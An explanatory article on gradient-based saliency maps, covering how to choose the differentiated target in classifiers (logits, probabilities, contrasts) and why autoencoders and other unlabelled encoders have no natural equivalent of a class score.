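# Saliency maps with and without a prediction class: what to differentiate in classifiers, autoencoders and other generative models

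## What is a saliency map, and which models is it asked to explain?

A saliency map is an array with one value for each pixel of an input image. Each value measures how strongly that pixel influences one number that a model computes, called the target here. Researchers mostly draw saliency maps for image classifiers, which are neural networks that give every image a score for each label on a fixed list. If a classifier ranks "dog" first for a photograph, the natural target is the dog score, and the map shows which pixels affect that score, which might be those in the muzzle, the lead or the grass. An autoencoder compresses the photograph into a short vector and rebuilds the photograph from that vector, and none of the numbers it computes has a label such as "dog". To draw a saliency map for an autoencoder, a researcher must therefore first decide what to use as the target.

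### The recipe for a classifier

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the recipe that most later work starts from. They begin with a model simple enough to read directly. Write the image I as one long vector of pixel values, and suppose that the score for class c is linear in those values:

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

Every pixel value then has its own weight in w_c, and the size of the weight says how much the pixel matters to class c. The score of a deep network is far from linear, so no such list of weights exists for it. Close to one particular image I₀, though, a linear function approximates the score (this is the first-order Taylor expansion):

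S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The gradient w serves as the weights for this image only, because w differs from image to image.

1. Pass the image through the network and choose a class c. Simonyan and colleagues took the top-ranked class for their pictures, and they used its raw score (the logit), before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities.
2. Backpropagate from that score to the pixels. This is the algorithm that trains the network, except that the weights stay fixed and the derivatives run all the way back to the input.
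3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, for red, green and blue. Keep the largest.

A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 therefore gets the value 0.9, and the map no longer records that more green would have lowered the score. Whether that loss matters depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, the large photo collection used to train most of these classifiers. They reason that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball".

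A large value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. To check, they turned the maps into object outlines with a colour-segmentation algorithm, drew boxes around the outlines, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The error, allowing five guesses per image, was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had box annotations to learn from. This is respectable for a network trained with only image labels, though the segmentation step helped by spreading a few salient pixels over the rest of the object.

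In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) had already defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of a class probability at one data point. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature raises or lowers the probability, and the size shows by how much. One of their examples separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species that share a single label. The explanation for one of those two species is that its petals are smaller than those of *versicolor*, and for the other that they are larger. Two flowers with the same label can get opposite explanations because the method describes the model only near one input.

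The other forerunner is more directly relevant to models without classes. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) took the gradient of a single hidden unit with respect to the input, in networks that had learned from unlabelled images. They used it to synthesise an image, starting from random pixels and repeatedly changing them to increase the unit's activation. A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative to mark the pixels of an existing photograph. Someone has to choose which unit to differentiate, but the calculation doesn't require a class.

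The class-score version is still the textbook account. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, defines a saliency map as a plot of |∂y_cat/∂x_i|, the sensitivity of the cat score to each input value. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) calls the technique "a foundational methodology" and restates the steps above. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) also teaches the gradient of the predicted class score. Its preface says an AI model distilled the book from online course notes, which if anything makes it better evidence of the common account.

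Birchfield tested the recipe in a small experiment. He trained a network to tell cats from cars, after adding a white square of five by five pixels to one corner of every car image in the training set. The network learned to rely on the square, scoring 98.0% on test images with it and 63.0% on clean ones. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the saliency map fell inside it 96% of the time, compared with 0% for a second network trained without the square. On clean images, the first network's map still peaked in that corner 56% of the time. The gradient of a class score can therefore find a known cause, at least in a toy case where the cause is very conspicuous.

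### Why one map needs one number

Suppose a model turns an input x, with n pixel values, into m outputs y₁ to y_m. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel value. It has m rows, one per output, and n columns. A saliency map can show only one of these rows. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values (Hanada), so a classifier with 1,000 classes has 30 million derivatives at each such image, and an autoencoder that outputs an image of the same size has 900 million.

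To get from many rows to one, take a weighted sum. Collect the weights in a vector v with one entry per output, and the map is

vᵀJ = v₁ × (row 1) + v₂ × (row 2) + … + v_m × (row m)

This is the gradient of the single number v · y, with v held constant, so choosing a target means choosing v. For a class score, v is 1 at the chosen class and 0 everywhere else. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from such a vector, setting the gradient to 1 for "tiger cat" and to 0 for every other class.

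Different choices of v describe different targets, so the maps can differ in which pixels matter and still all be correct. For example, a model with three input pixels and two outputs might have a Jacobian with rows (2, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). With v = (1, 0), the map is (2, −1, 0), and the third pixel is irrelevant. With v = (1, 1), the map is (2, 0, 3). The second pixel's entry is zero, although both outputs depend on it, because the two effects cancel. With v = (1, −1), the map is (2, −2, −3). The two effects now add, so the second pixel's entry doubles in size.

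The chain rule also covers targets that are not weighted sums, such as the squared length of the output vector, y₁² + … + y_m². The gradient of any smooth function g(y) with respect to the pixels is vᵀJ, where v is the gradient of g at the current output. For the squared length, v = 2y, so the weights depend on the image. *STAR* (2026), a paper on robot control, also uses weights that depend on the image, because its model outputs an action vector and has no class scores. It projects the action vector onto its own direction and treats that direction as a constant while differentiating, so v points along the action the robot is about to take.

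Working with v also saves computation. A deep network is a chain of layers, and its Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, J = J_L … J₂J₁. Backpropagation multiplies vᵀ by J_L, then multiplies the result by the Jacobian of the layer before it, and so on back to the pixels. Every intermediate result is a vector, so the computer never builds the full Jacobian. One backward pass gives vᵀJ for any chosen v, whereas computing the whole Jacobian takes one pass per row. With the whole Jacobian, one could add up the absolute values of the rows and avoid the cancellation in the example above, but would still have to decide how much weight to give each row.

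### Other ways to draw the map

Plain gradient maps look noisy and have at least one known blind spot. Several methods are meant to fix these problems, and later sections apply most of them to models without classes.

**SmoothGrad** adds random noise to copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that the derivative for a single pixel can vary widely between images that look identical to a person, so an average over similar images should be more meaningful than the derivative at one image. Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well for them, and using more than about 50 copies changed the result little. They judged the maps by eye because there was no correct map to compare them with.

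**Integrated Gradients** deals with the blind spot, which is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would report that x has no influence, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′, usually a black image, and to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

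IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In general, the attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough. The user has to choose a baseline as well as a target. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero because x_i − x′_i is zero, even if the object in question is a black ball.

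**Gradient SHAP** uses many baselines, which makes the choice of baseline less arbitrary. It draws baselines at random from a set of reference images, adds a little noise to the input, evaluates the gradient at a random point between the two, multiplies it by their difference, and averages the results. The name refers to the Shapley value, a rule for sharing costs that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ and the Shapley value splits it equally. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Gradient SHAP moves along straight lines, so with that single baseline and no noise it would also give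 all the credit to x₁.

**Grad-CAM** stops the backward pass early, usually at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get its weight, sum the weighted maps, and set negative values to zero. For the networks they used, the result is a heatmap of 14 by 14 cells, which they enlarge to image size. Its single-guess error in localising objects is 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient on the same classifier. They add that any differentiable activation, such as one for a word in a caption, can replace the class score.

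*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014) introduced **Guided Backpropagation**, which changes the backward pass. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at any ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the gradient wherever it is negative, so only positive gradients pass back through each ReLU. The resulting maps look cleaner, but they no longer equal vᵀJ for any chosen v, so they don't exactly measure the target's sensitivity.

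**Masking methods** change the image and measure how the target output changes. The simplest slides a grey patch across the image and records how far the target score drops at each position, which takes many forward passes but no gradients. Newer versions search for a mask. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a chosen output unchanged. In one test, the classifier gives a picture of a sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The mask selects the white scoop when the target is "ice cream" and the brown drizzle when it is "chocolate sauce", with all other settings the same. The chosen output can also be the whole vector that an encoder produces, in which case no class is needed.

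Each of these methods needs a target. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on the gradient methods, marks the target on each map with a superscript c, for the output class. A few techniques need no target because they display a layer's activations or attention weights directly. They show what is active inside the network, which may not be what a particular output depends on.

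### The models without labels

An **autoencoder** consists of two networks. The encoder h turns the input x into a representation h(x), usually much shorter than x, and the decoder g turns the representation back into an image. Training adjusts both networks until g(h(x)) is close to x, typically by minimising the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the two. The target is the input itself, so training needs no labels. Erhan and colleagues worked with a variant, the denoising autoencoder, which is trained to restore a clean image from a corrupted one.

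A **variational autoencoder (VAE)** replaces the single representation with a probability distribution. For each component of the representation (a latent unit) the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The model draws a random vector z from that distribution and decodes it. Its training loss has two terms:

loss(x) = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first is the reconstruction term, which is small when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. Under the common assumption of Gaussian pixel noise, it equals the squared reconstruction error up to a scale factor and an additive constant. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It pulls the encoder's distribution q towards a fixed prior p, normally a standard Gaussian. With that prior, each latent unit contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero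 when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Because z is drawn at random, a gradient that passes through the decoder changes from one draw to the next unless the user fixes z at its mean.

A **contrastive encoder** has no decoder. Hanada describes training one by cropping, rotating or recolouring each unlabelled picture to make two altered copies. The encoder is then adjusted so that the representations of the two copies point in nearly the same direction, while those of copies of different pictures do not. If the representations have length one, their dot product should be near 1 for matching pairs and near 0 for the rest. SimCLR, probably the best-known method of this type, trains the encoder to identify a copy's partner among the other images in the batch. This training assumes that two random pictures show different things. Hanada notes that the assumption fails for handwritten digits, where one random pair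 in ten shows the same digit.

For all three, J exists and backpropagation runs as usual, but what the rows of J represent changes. Birchfield's book gives an example in a chapter on reusing networks for new tasks. It takes ResNet-18, a standard classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes, and deletes the final layer, so that the network outputs the 512 numbers that layer took as input. Before the deletion, each row of the Jacobian belongs to a named class, so a user who wants a map of "tabby cat" knows which row to take. Afterwards, the Jacobian has 512 rows identified only by index numbers.

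## Why must a class be chosen, and does choosing one settle the map?

A user who would rather not single out a class could give every class the same weight, v = (1, 1, …, 1), so that the map describes the sum of all the outputs. For a classifier that ends in a softmax, this map is blank. The probabilities of the m classes add up to 1 for every image, and a constant has no gradient:

∇p₁ + ∇p₂ + … + ∇p_m = 0

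Here ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the pixels. If brightening a pixel makes one class more probable, it lowers the total probability of the other classes by the same amount.

The logits don't have to add up to a fixed number, so their sum can have a gradient, but the predictions do not determine what that gradient is. The softmax turns the logits z₁ to z_m into probabilities by the formula

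p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax both gain a factor exp(g(x)), which cancels. But the sum of the logits changes by m × g(x), and g can be any function. If g(x) is minus the average logit, the sum is zero for every image and its map is blank too. A different g could make the map brightest in any corner of the image.

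Some targets, such as the entropy of the predicted probabilities, treat all classes alike and still have a gradient that depends on the predictions. Entropy is high when the classifier is undecided, so its map shows which pixels affect how undecided the classifier is, not which pixels support its answer. To see which pixels support "dog", the user has to choose that class as the target.

### Logit or probability

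Naming a class still leaves two candidates for the target, the logit and the probability. They are easiest to compare through the logarithm of the probability:

log p_c = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Differentiating the last term gives Σ_j exp(z_j)∇z_j divided by Σ_j exp(z_j). This is the mean of all the logit gradients, with each class weighted by its probability. Hence

∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

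The logit map is the first term alone, and the log-probability map subtracts the weighted mean from it. Adding g(x) to every logit adds ∇g to both terms, so the log-probability map stays the same.

Take a model with three pixels and three classes, whose logits are

A = 2x₁ + x₃, B = 2x₂ + x₃, C = x₃

At the image x = (1, 1, 1), the logits are 3, 3 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The logit map for A is (2, 0, 1). Subtracting the probability-weighted mean of the three logit gradients, about (0.94, 0.94, 1), gives a log-probability map for A of about (1.06, −0.94, 0). The third pixel's value is zero because it raises all three logits equally and so cannot change any probability. The second pixel doesn't appear in A's logit, but it gets a large negative value because it raises the logit of B, the main competing class. In a model that tells dog breeds apart, x₃ might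 be fur, which every breed has, and x₁ and x₂ might be features of two particular breeds.

The gradient of the probability is ∇p_c = p_c ∇log p_c, so at any one image the probability's map has the same pattern as the log-probability map and differs only in scale. Lerma and Lucas (2023) compared the two in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* and could barely see a difference with Grad-CAM. They did see a difference with a variant that, like Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path of images. This fits the formula, because p_c varies along the path, which changes how much each image contributes.

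Lerma and Lucas mostly favour taking the gradient of the probability rather than the logit. For an image of class c, the usual training loss is −log p_c, so the gradient of p_c alone captures a pixel's whole effect on the loss, whereas with logits one would need the gradients of every class. But the gradient of a probability fades as the classifier becomes certain. It is proportional to ∇z_c minus the probability-weighted mean of all the logit gradients, and when p_c is close to 1, that mean is almost equal to ∇z_c, so the two nearly cancel. For methods that take a single gradient, such as Grad-CAM, Lerma and Lucas therefore think logits may work better.

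Many users may not know whether their map explains a logit or a probability. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, note that classifiers written with the PyTorch library usually output logits, without a final softmax. Tools such as Captum then apply Integrated Gradients to those logits, although Wang and Wang describe Integrated Gradients as a method for explaining probabilities.

### Same predictions, different maps

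Adding g(x) to every logit also changes the map of a single logit, from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". In the example above, adding 10x₂ to every logit changes the map for A from (2, 0, 1) to (2, 10, 1). The classifier's predictions stay the same, but the brightest pixel is now x₂, which supports B.

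Logit maps of real networks often pick out the object, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a classifier contains an accidental model of what its images look like. If all classes are equally common, one can read exp(z_c(x)), up to a constant factor, as the probability density of the image x among pictures of class c. The logit gradient then shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of class c. They propose that maps look sensible when the classifier's density resembles the real one.

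To test the idea, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra penalty that pulls the hidden density towards the real one. The penalty made the gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, while pushing the density the other way made them worse. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. If they are right, a good-looking logit map may partly show what dogs look like rather than how the network tells dogs from cats.

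Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, show how someone could exploit the freedom on purpose. They took VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier, and changed it as follows:

1. Add up the activations in the upper-left cell of the last pooling layer, across all its channels.
2. Multiply the total by 10.
3. Add the result to every logit.

The altered network must, by algebra, give the same probabilities as the original for every image, so its predictions cannot reveal the change. Its Grad-CAM maps computed from logits moved to the upper-left corner, whether the target was "soccer ball", "maze" or a dog. The maps computed from probabilities did not change. These map results come from only a few pictures.

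Lerma and Lucas add that something similar might arise without an attacker, since the loss doesn't depend on the added term and further training cannot remove it. This is possible, but the same algebra suggests that ordinary networks are fairly safe. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit c is p_c minus the target value (1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest), and these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. With plain gradient descent, the updates to the final layer's weights therefore also sum to zero over the classes. The average logit keeps its small random initial weights, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks them. A large common term would have to come from something else, such as a different optimiser or a deliberate edit.

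Another remedy is to change the training loss. *How to Probe* (2025) studies probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on the output of a finished encoder. It describes two probes that have the same predictions and loss for every input but vastly different importance maps. Binary cross-entropy prevents this by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question with its own probability. Adding a constant to every logit then changes the predictions, and the loss penalises a probe that raises the logits of wrong classes. Because the probabilities need not add up to 1, equal weights give a map of the expected number of labels that apply, rather than a blank map, but this still doesn't explain any single label.

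Probability maps are not completely reliable either. Two networks with identical probabilities have identical probability maps, but Srinivas and Fleuret note that networks with nearly equal losses can have very different loss gradients. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1.

### A test with a planted cause

The argument so far supports probabilities, but Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) got more mixed results in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. Their experiment resembles Birchfield's test with the white square, on a larger scale. They retrained networks to assign images containing a planted pattern, the trigger, to a class they chose. A map of that class should then mark the trigger. They tried nine methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small photographs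 in ten classes) and a set of traffic signs, and scored each map in two ways. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger that falls among the map's top-ranked pixels. For the attack success rate, they replaced the top-ranked pixels with those of the clean image and checked whether the network still chose the planted class.

Logits gave better trigger recall than probabilities for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and methods related to either. Probabilities worked better for Grad-CAM and FullGrad, a method that also counts the gradients of the network's bias terms. Lerma and Lucas had recommended the reverse for both groups. They argued mostly from the formulas, with a few pictures, so the measurements should count for more when the goal is to find a planted cause in a network that nobody has altered to mislead the maps.

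The scoring may have favoured logits, though. A poisoned photograph of a stop sign still contains the stop sign, which supports a rival class. Changing the sign's pixels affects the probability of the planted class, so a correct probability map should mark them, but trigger recall counts this as an error. The marks are especially likely when the user takes absolute values, as Yang and colleagues did for gradient methods. Yang and colleagues also found that the gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew, which they attribute to the softmax. Their three datasets also differ in image size and content, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

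### Which class, and against what?

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes the two usual choices of class as the true label, if known, and the label with the highest predicted probability. They differ only when the classifier is wrong. In that case, the map for the predicted label concerns the answer the network gave, while the map for the true label concerns the support for the correct answer.

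In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network classified a photograph of a black-footed albatross, giving "albatross" a probability of 0.221 and "northern fulmar", a similar seabird, 0.731. The Grad-CAM maps for both logits covered the bird, so changing the class made little difference to the map. The maps were also a poor guide to the decision. Blurring the pixels that the albatross map marked as negative should have raised the probability of "albatross", but lowered it from 0.221 to 0.013.

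Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, can have the same problem as Grad-CAM. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that, for a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the method produced the same map for both classes, marking both animals. A contrastive version, which also uses the other classes, marked only the zebra for "zebra". *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes the change as a move from "Why P?" to "Why P, rather than Q?".

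In terms of v, a contrast has a positive weight for one output and negative weights for others. Crabbé and van der Schaar give a medical example, a model that predicts the risk of death from prostate cancer with and without treatment. The difference between the two outputs is the effect of the treatment, which may be what the doctor wants explained. With many classes, the user also has to decide how much each rival counts. Wang and Wang compare three rules:

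- Mean contrast subtracts the average map of all the other classes.
- Max contrast subtracts the map of the strongest rival only. For the top two classes this gives two maps that are exact negatives of each other, with nothing about the third.
- Weighted contrast subtracts all the rivals, each in proportion to its probability.

The weighted rule is the probability map again. Separating class c from the rest in the earlier formula gives

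∇log p_c = (1 − p_c) × (∇z_c − Σ_{s≠c} α_s ∇z_s), with α_s = p_s / (1 − p_c)

The second bracket is the weighted contrast, so a user can get it from a single backward pass by choosing the probability as the target.

For the albatross, blurring according to the weighted map raised the probability from 0.221 to 0.835. Wang and Wang repeated the test on several datasets, using photographs in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the pixels that a map marked as positive for this second class, blurred the rest, and measured the second class's probability relative to that of the top class. On bird photographs, this relative probability rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with the ordinary Grad-CAM map and to 0.776 with the weighted one. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated this with their own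 code and found a rise from 0.288 to 0.461 with the ordinary map and to 0.759 with the weighted one. They confirmed that logit maps for the top two classes look much alike and that the weighted maps are almost complementary, although their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals.

The results therefore seem reliable, but the test measures probability, which favours probability maps. In another experiment, Wang and Wang slightly changed pixels in the direction each map indicated, using nine ImageNet networks. As the maps' targets would suggest, the logit map raised the logit, and the weighted map raised the probability and the accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern. Wang and Wang conclude that logit maps are better at locating the object and probability maps are better at contrasting classes, so the choice should depend on the purpose.

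Both teams also found that mean contrast looked almost the same as the ordinary logit map, and attributed this to the small factor (1/199 for 200 kinds of bird) that multiplies each rival class's logit. However, subtracting the average logit would remove a large common term no matter how many classes there were. The similarity therefore suggests that the common term was small in these networks, as we would expect from the cancelling updates. In such a network, the map of one logit is already close to a comparison between that class and the average class.

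Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest avoiding the choice of a single class by computing a map for every class probability and adding the maps up, each weighted by the probability of its class. The weighted sum is close to one class's map when that class dominates, and they argue that it takes account of all the leading classes when several are nearly tied. For methods in which the map of a sum is the sum of the maps, one pass is enough, with the target Σ_j p_j(x) p_j(x̃), where x stays fixed and the method varies x̃.

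Because of the zero-sum rule, the class gradients can cancel in the mix. If two classes have a probability of 0.5 each, their gradients are exact opposites with equal weights, so the mix is blank. In general, the gradient version equals the gradient of ½ Σ_j p_j², a quantity that is large when the classifier is confident and small when it isn't. Like the entropy, it shows what makes the classifier certain, not what supports a particular class. Taking absolute values before adding would prevent the cancellation, but the user would then have to compute a separate map for every class instead of using the one-pass shortcut.

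In the three-pixel example, all these targets apply to the same model and the same image:

| Target | Map for (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|
| Sum of the probabilities | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sum of the logits | (2, 2, 3) |
| Logit of A | (2, 0, 1) |
| Log-probability of A | (1.06, −0.94, 0) |
| A against the mean of B and C | (2, −1, 0) |
| A against B | (2, −2, 0) |
| A against B and C, weighted by probability | (2, −1.76, 0) |
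| Probability-weighted mix of all classes | (0.02, 0.02, 0) |

The mix gives x₁ and x₂ the same small positive value because raising either one lowers the model's probability for C.

### Maps that hardly depend on the class

So far, a different target has meant a different map, at least in principle. But with Guided Backpropagation, which lets only positive gradients through each ReLU, the choice of class makes almost no difference to the map. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why, starting with a network that has random weights, one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer of logits.

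1. The convolutional layer compares each small patch of the image with many filters. The ReLU passes on only the filters that match the patch, meaning that their dot product with it is positive.
2. On the way back, the ordinary gradient adds up the matching filters, each multiplied by its weight in the chosen logit. The weights are as often negative as positive, so the sum looks like random noise.
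3. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative weights and adds up the rest. Random filters that match a patch lean towards it and differ in every other direction, so the other directions cancel and the sum resembles the patch.
4. Putting all the patches back in place gives approximately the original image. The chosen class affects which filters drop out, but with enough filters the average is about the same for any class.

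In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. The early filters respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges disappear, leaving a clean picture of the object with some of the background gone. A viewer could easily take this for a map of what the network used to recognise the object.

Nie and colleagues checked the explanation on VGG-16, another standard ImageNet classifier. For each of 10,000 images, they picked two classes at random, drew a map for each class, and measured the distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for plain gradients than for Guided Backpropagation. They also imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

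The panda result is hard to interpret for the plain gradient, because its maps can vary widely between images that look identical, even when the class stays the same. The distances are also hard to interpret, because they were large for plain gradients even in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the maps are noise and the classes mean nothing. A large distance between two classes' maps therefore doesn't show that either map is informative. The small distances for Guided Backpropagation are stronger evidence, since a map that barely changes between classes can contain little information about either.

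## Why do autoencoders have no equivalent of a class score?

A class score can be the target of a saliency map because a class label names an output, such as "dog", and fixes what it measures. The training loss rises whenever the dog output is low for a picture of a dog. The label also defines the question people use the map to answer, which Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, put as "Which pixels were decisive for this particular classification made by the model?" An autoencoder trained on the same photographs makes no classification. Brocki and Chung point out that it has no prediction vector from which to pick a class score, only the latent space (the space of possible representations), and that it isn't clear in advance how to get a saliency map from that.

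### Outputs without names

Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that the user of a classifier understands the axes of both its input and its output, since these are pixels and labels, while the user of an encoder understands only the input axes. In one of their illustrations, an encoder places examples in a plane for clustering, and the user has no obvious reason to explain the first coordinate, h₁, rather than the second, h₂. A gradient method doesn't help with this choice, since it returns a map for any index the user enters.

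*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) mentions two ways to attach names to latent units. One is to force each unit to match a concept during training, but this requires concept labels for every training image, which is usually impractical. The other is to train the model so that different units track different properties of the image, and then work out by hand what each unit tracks. This requires changing the training, so it doesn't help with a model that is already trained.

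The second approach sometimes works. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) show a face model in which changing one latent unit turns the head from side to side in the decoded picture. The model is a β-VAE, a VAE whose Kullback–Leibler term has an extra weight β. A person looking at the decoded pictures would call the unit "head angle". But this name is less well supported than a class label, because the loss penalises a classifier if its "dog" output responds to cats, whereas no term in the β-VAE's loss refers to head angle. The unit might also respond to hair length in faces that nobody checked.

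### The decoder returns another image

One could try to differentiate an autoencoder's output, but that output consists of many values. The VAE that Brocki and Chung trained on faces compresses each colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 values, to 400 latent units and returns 49,152 values.

These outputs have names, such as "the red value in row 40, column 12", and training fixes what they measure, since exchanging two output pixels would generally increase the reconstruction error. But asking why one of them has a particular value isn't useful, because most of the answer is already known. If an output pixel is red, this is mostly because the input pixel in that position was red and training penalised any difference between the two.

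The map of one output pixel could still be informative. With only 400 numbers for the whole face, the model cannot copy every pixel separately, so the colour at one point of the reconstruction must partly depend on input pixels elsewhere. But there are 49,152 such maps for each image, and to combine them the user must choose a weighting vector v, which was the original problem. Equal weights would give a map of the reconstruction's total brightness, which is a clear target but one that few people would want explained.

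### An autoencoder with three pixels

The latent units are a more natural place to look, because there are fewer of them and each can depend on the whole image. They have a problem besides the missing names, which is easiest to see in a very small model. Take an autoencoder with three input pixels and two latent units:

- encoder: h = (x₁, x₂)
- decoder: (h₁, h₂, 0)

For the input (3, 1, 5), the representation is (3, 1) and the reconstruction is (3, 1, 0). The map of unit 1 is (1, 0, 0) and the map of unit 2 is (0, 1, 0). Both maps are zero at the third pixel, although it is the brightest, because the encoder ignores it.

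Now rotate the representation by 45 degrees, so that the new units are

h₁′ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h₂′ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

The representation of the same input becomes about (2.83, −1.41). If the decoder first rotates this back to (3, 1), it returns (3, 1, 0) as before. The two autoencoders then give identical reconstructions for every input, but their maps differ. The map of unit 1 changes from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the map of unit 2 changes from (0, 1, 0) to about (−0.71, 0.71, 0). Unit 1, which depended only on the first pixel, now depends equally on the first two.

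The decoder can also reverse changes other than rotations. If the encoder instead outputs (x₁ + 10x₂, x₂), the decoder can subtract ten times the second unit from the first. The reconstruction is still (3, 1, 0), but the map of unit 1 is now (1, 10, 0).

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, give the general argument for linear autoencoders, in which the encoder is a matrix W₁ and the decoder a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix G, replace W₁ by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹. The reconstruction stays the same because

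W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x

The argument also applies to deep autoencoders if the encoder ends with a linear layer and the decoder begins with one, since these two layers can absorb G and G⁻¹ respectively. If the encoder ends with a ReLU, it cannot output negative values such as −1.41, which rules out most rotations, but G can still swap units or multiply them by positive numbers.

By the chain rule, the changed encoder has Jacobian GJ, where J is the Jacobian of the original encoder. The first row of GJ is gᵀJ, where gᵀ is the first row of G. Any non-zero vector can be the first row of an invertible matrix, so for every non-zero weighting vector v, vᵀJ is the map of "unit 1" in some autoencoder that reconstructs equally well. The logits were less ambiguous, because the only possible change was to add the same function to all of them.

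Some facts about the representation don't depend on the coordinates. In the example, the third pixel has a value of zero in every unit's map, whatever G is. According to Kunin and colleagues, a linear autoencoder at its best solution projects each image onto the k directions in which the training images vary most, where k is the number of latent units. Training determines the space that these directions span, but not which axes within it become the units.

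### Which coordinates does training leave open?

Most autoencoders are trained with a loss that includes other terms besides the reconstruction error, and these terms can rule out some of these changes. Kunin and colleagues analyse a common one, which penalises the squared weights of the encoder and decoder. In the three-pixel example, the squared weights add up to 4 for both the original autoencoder and the rotated one, but to 204 for the version with 10x₂ in its first unit. The penalty therefore discourages stretching and skewing but has no effect on rotations and reflections.

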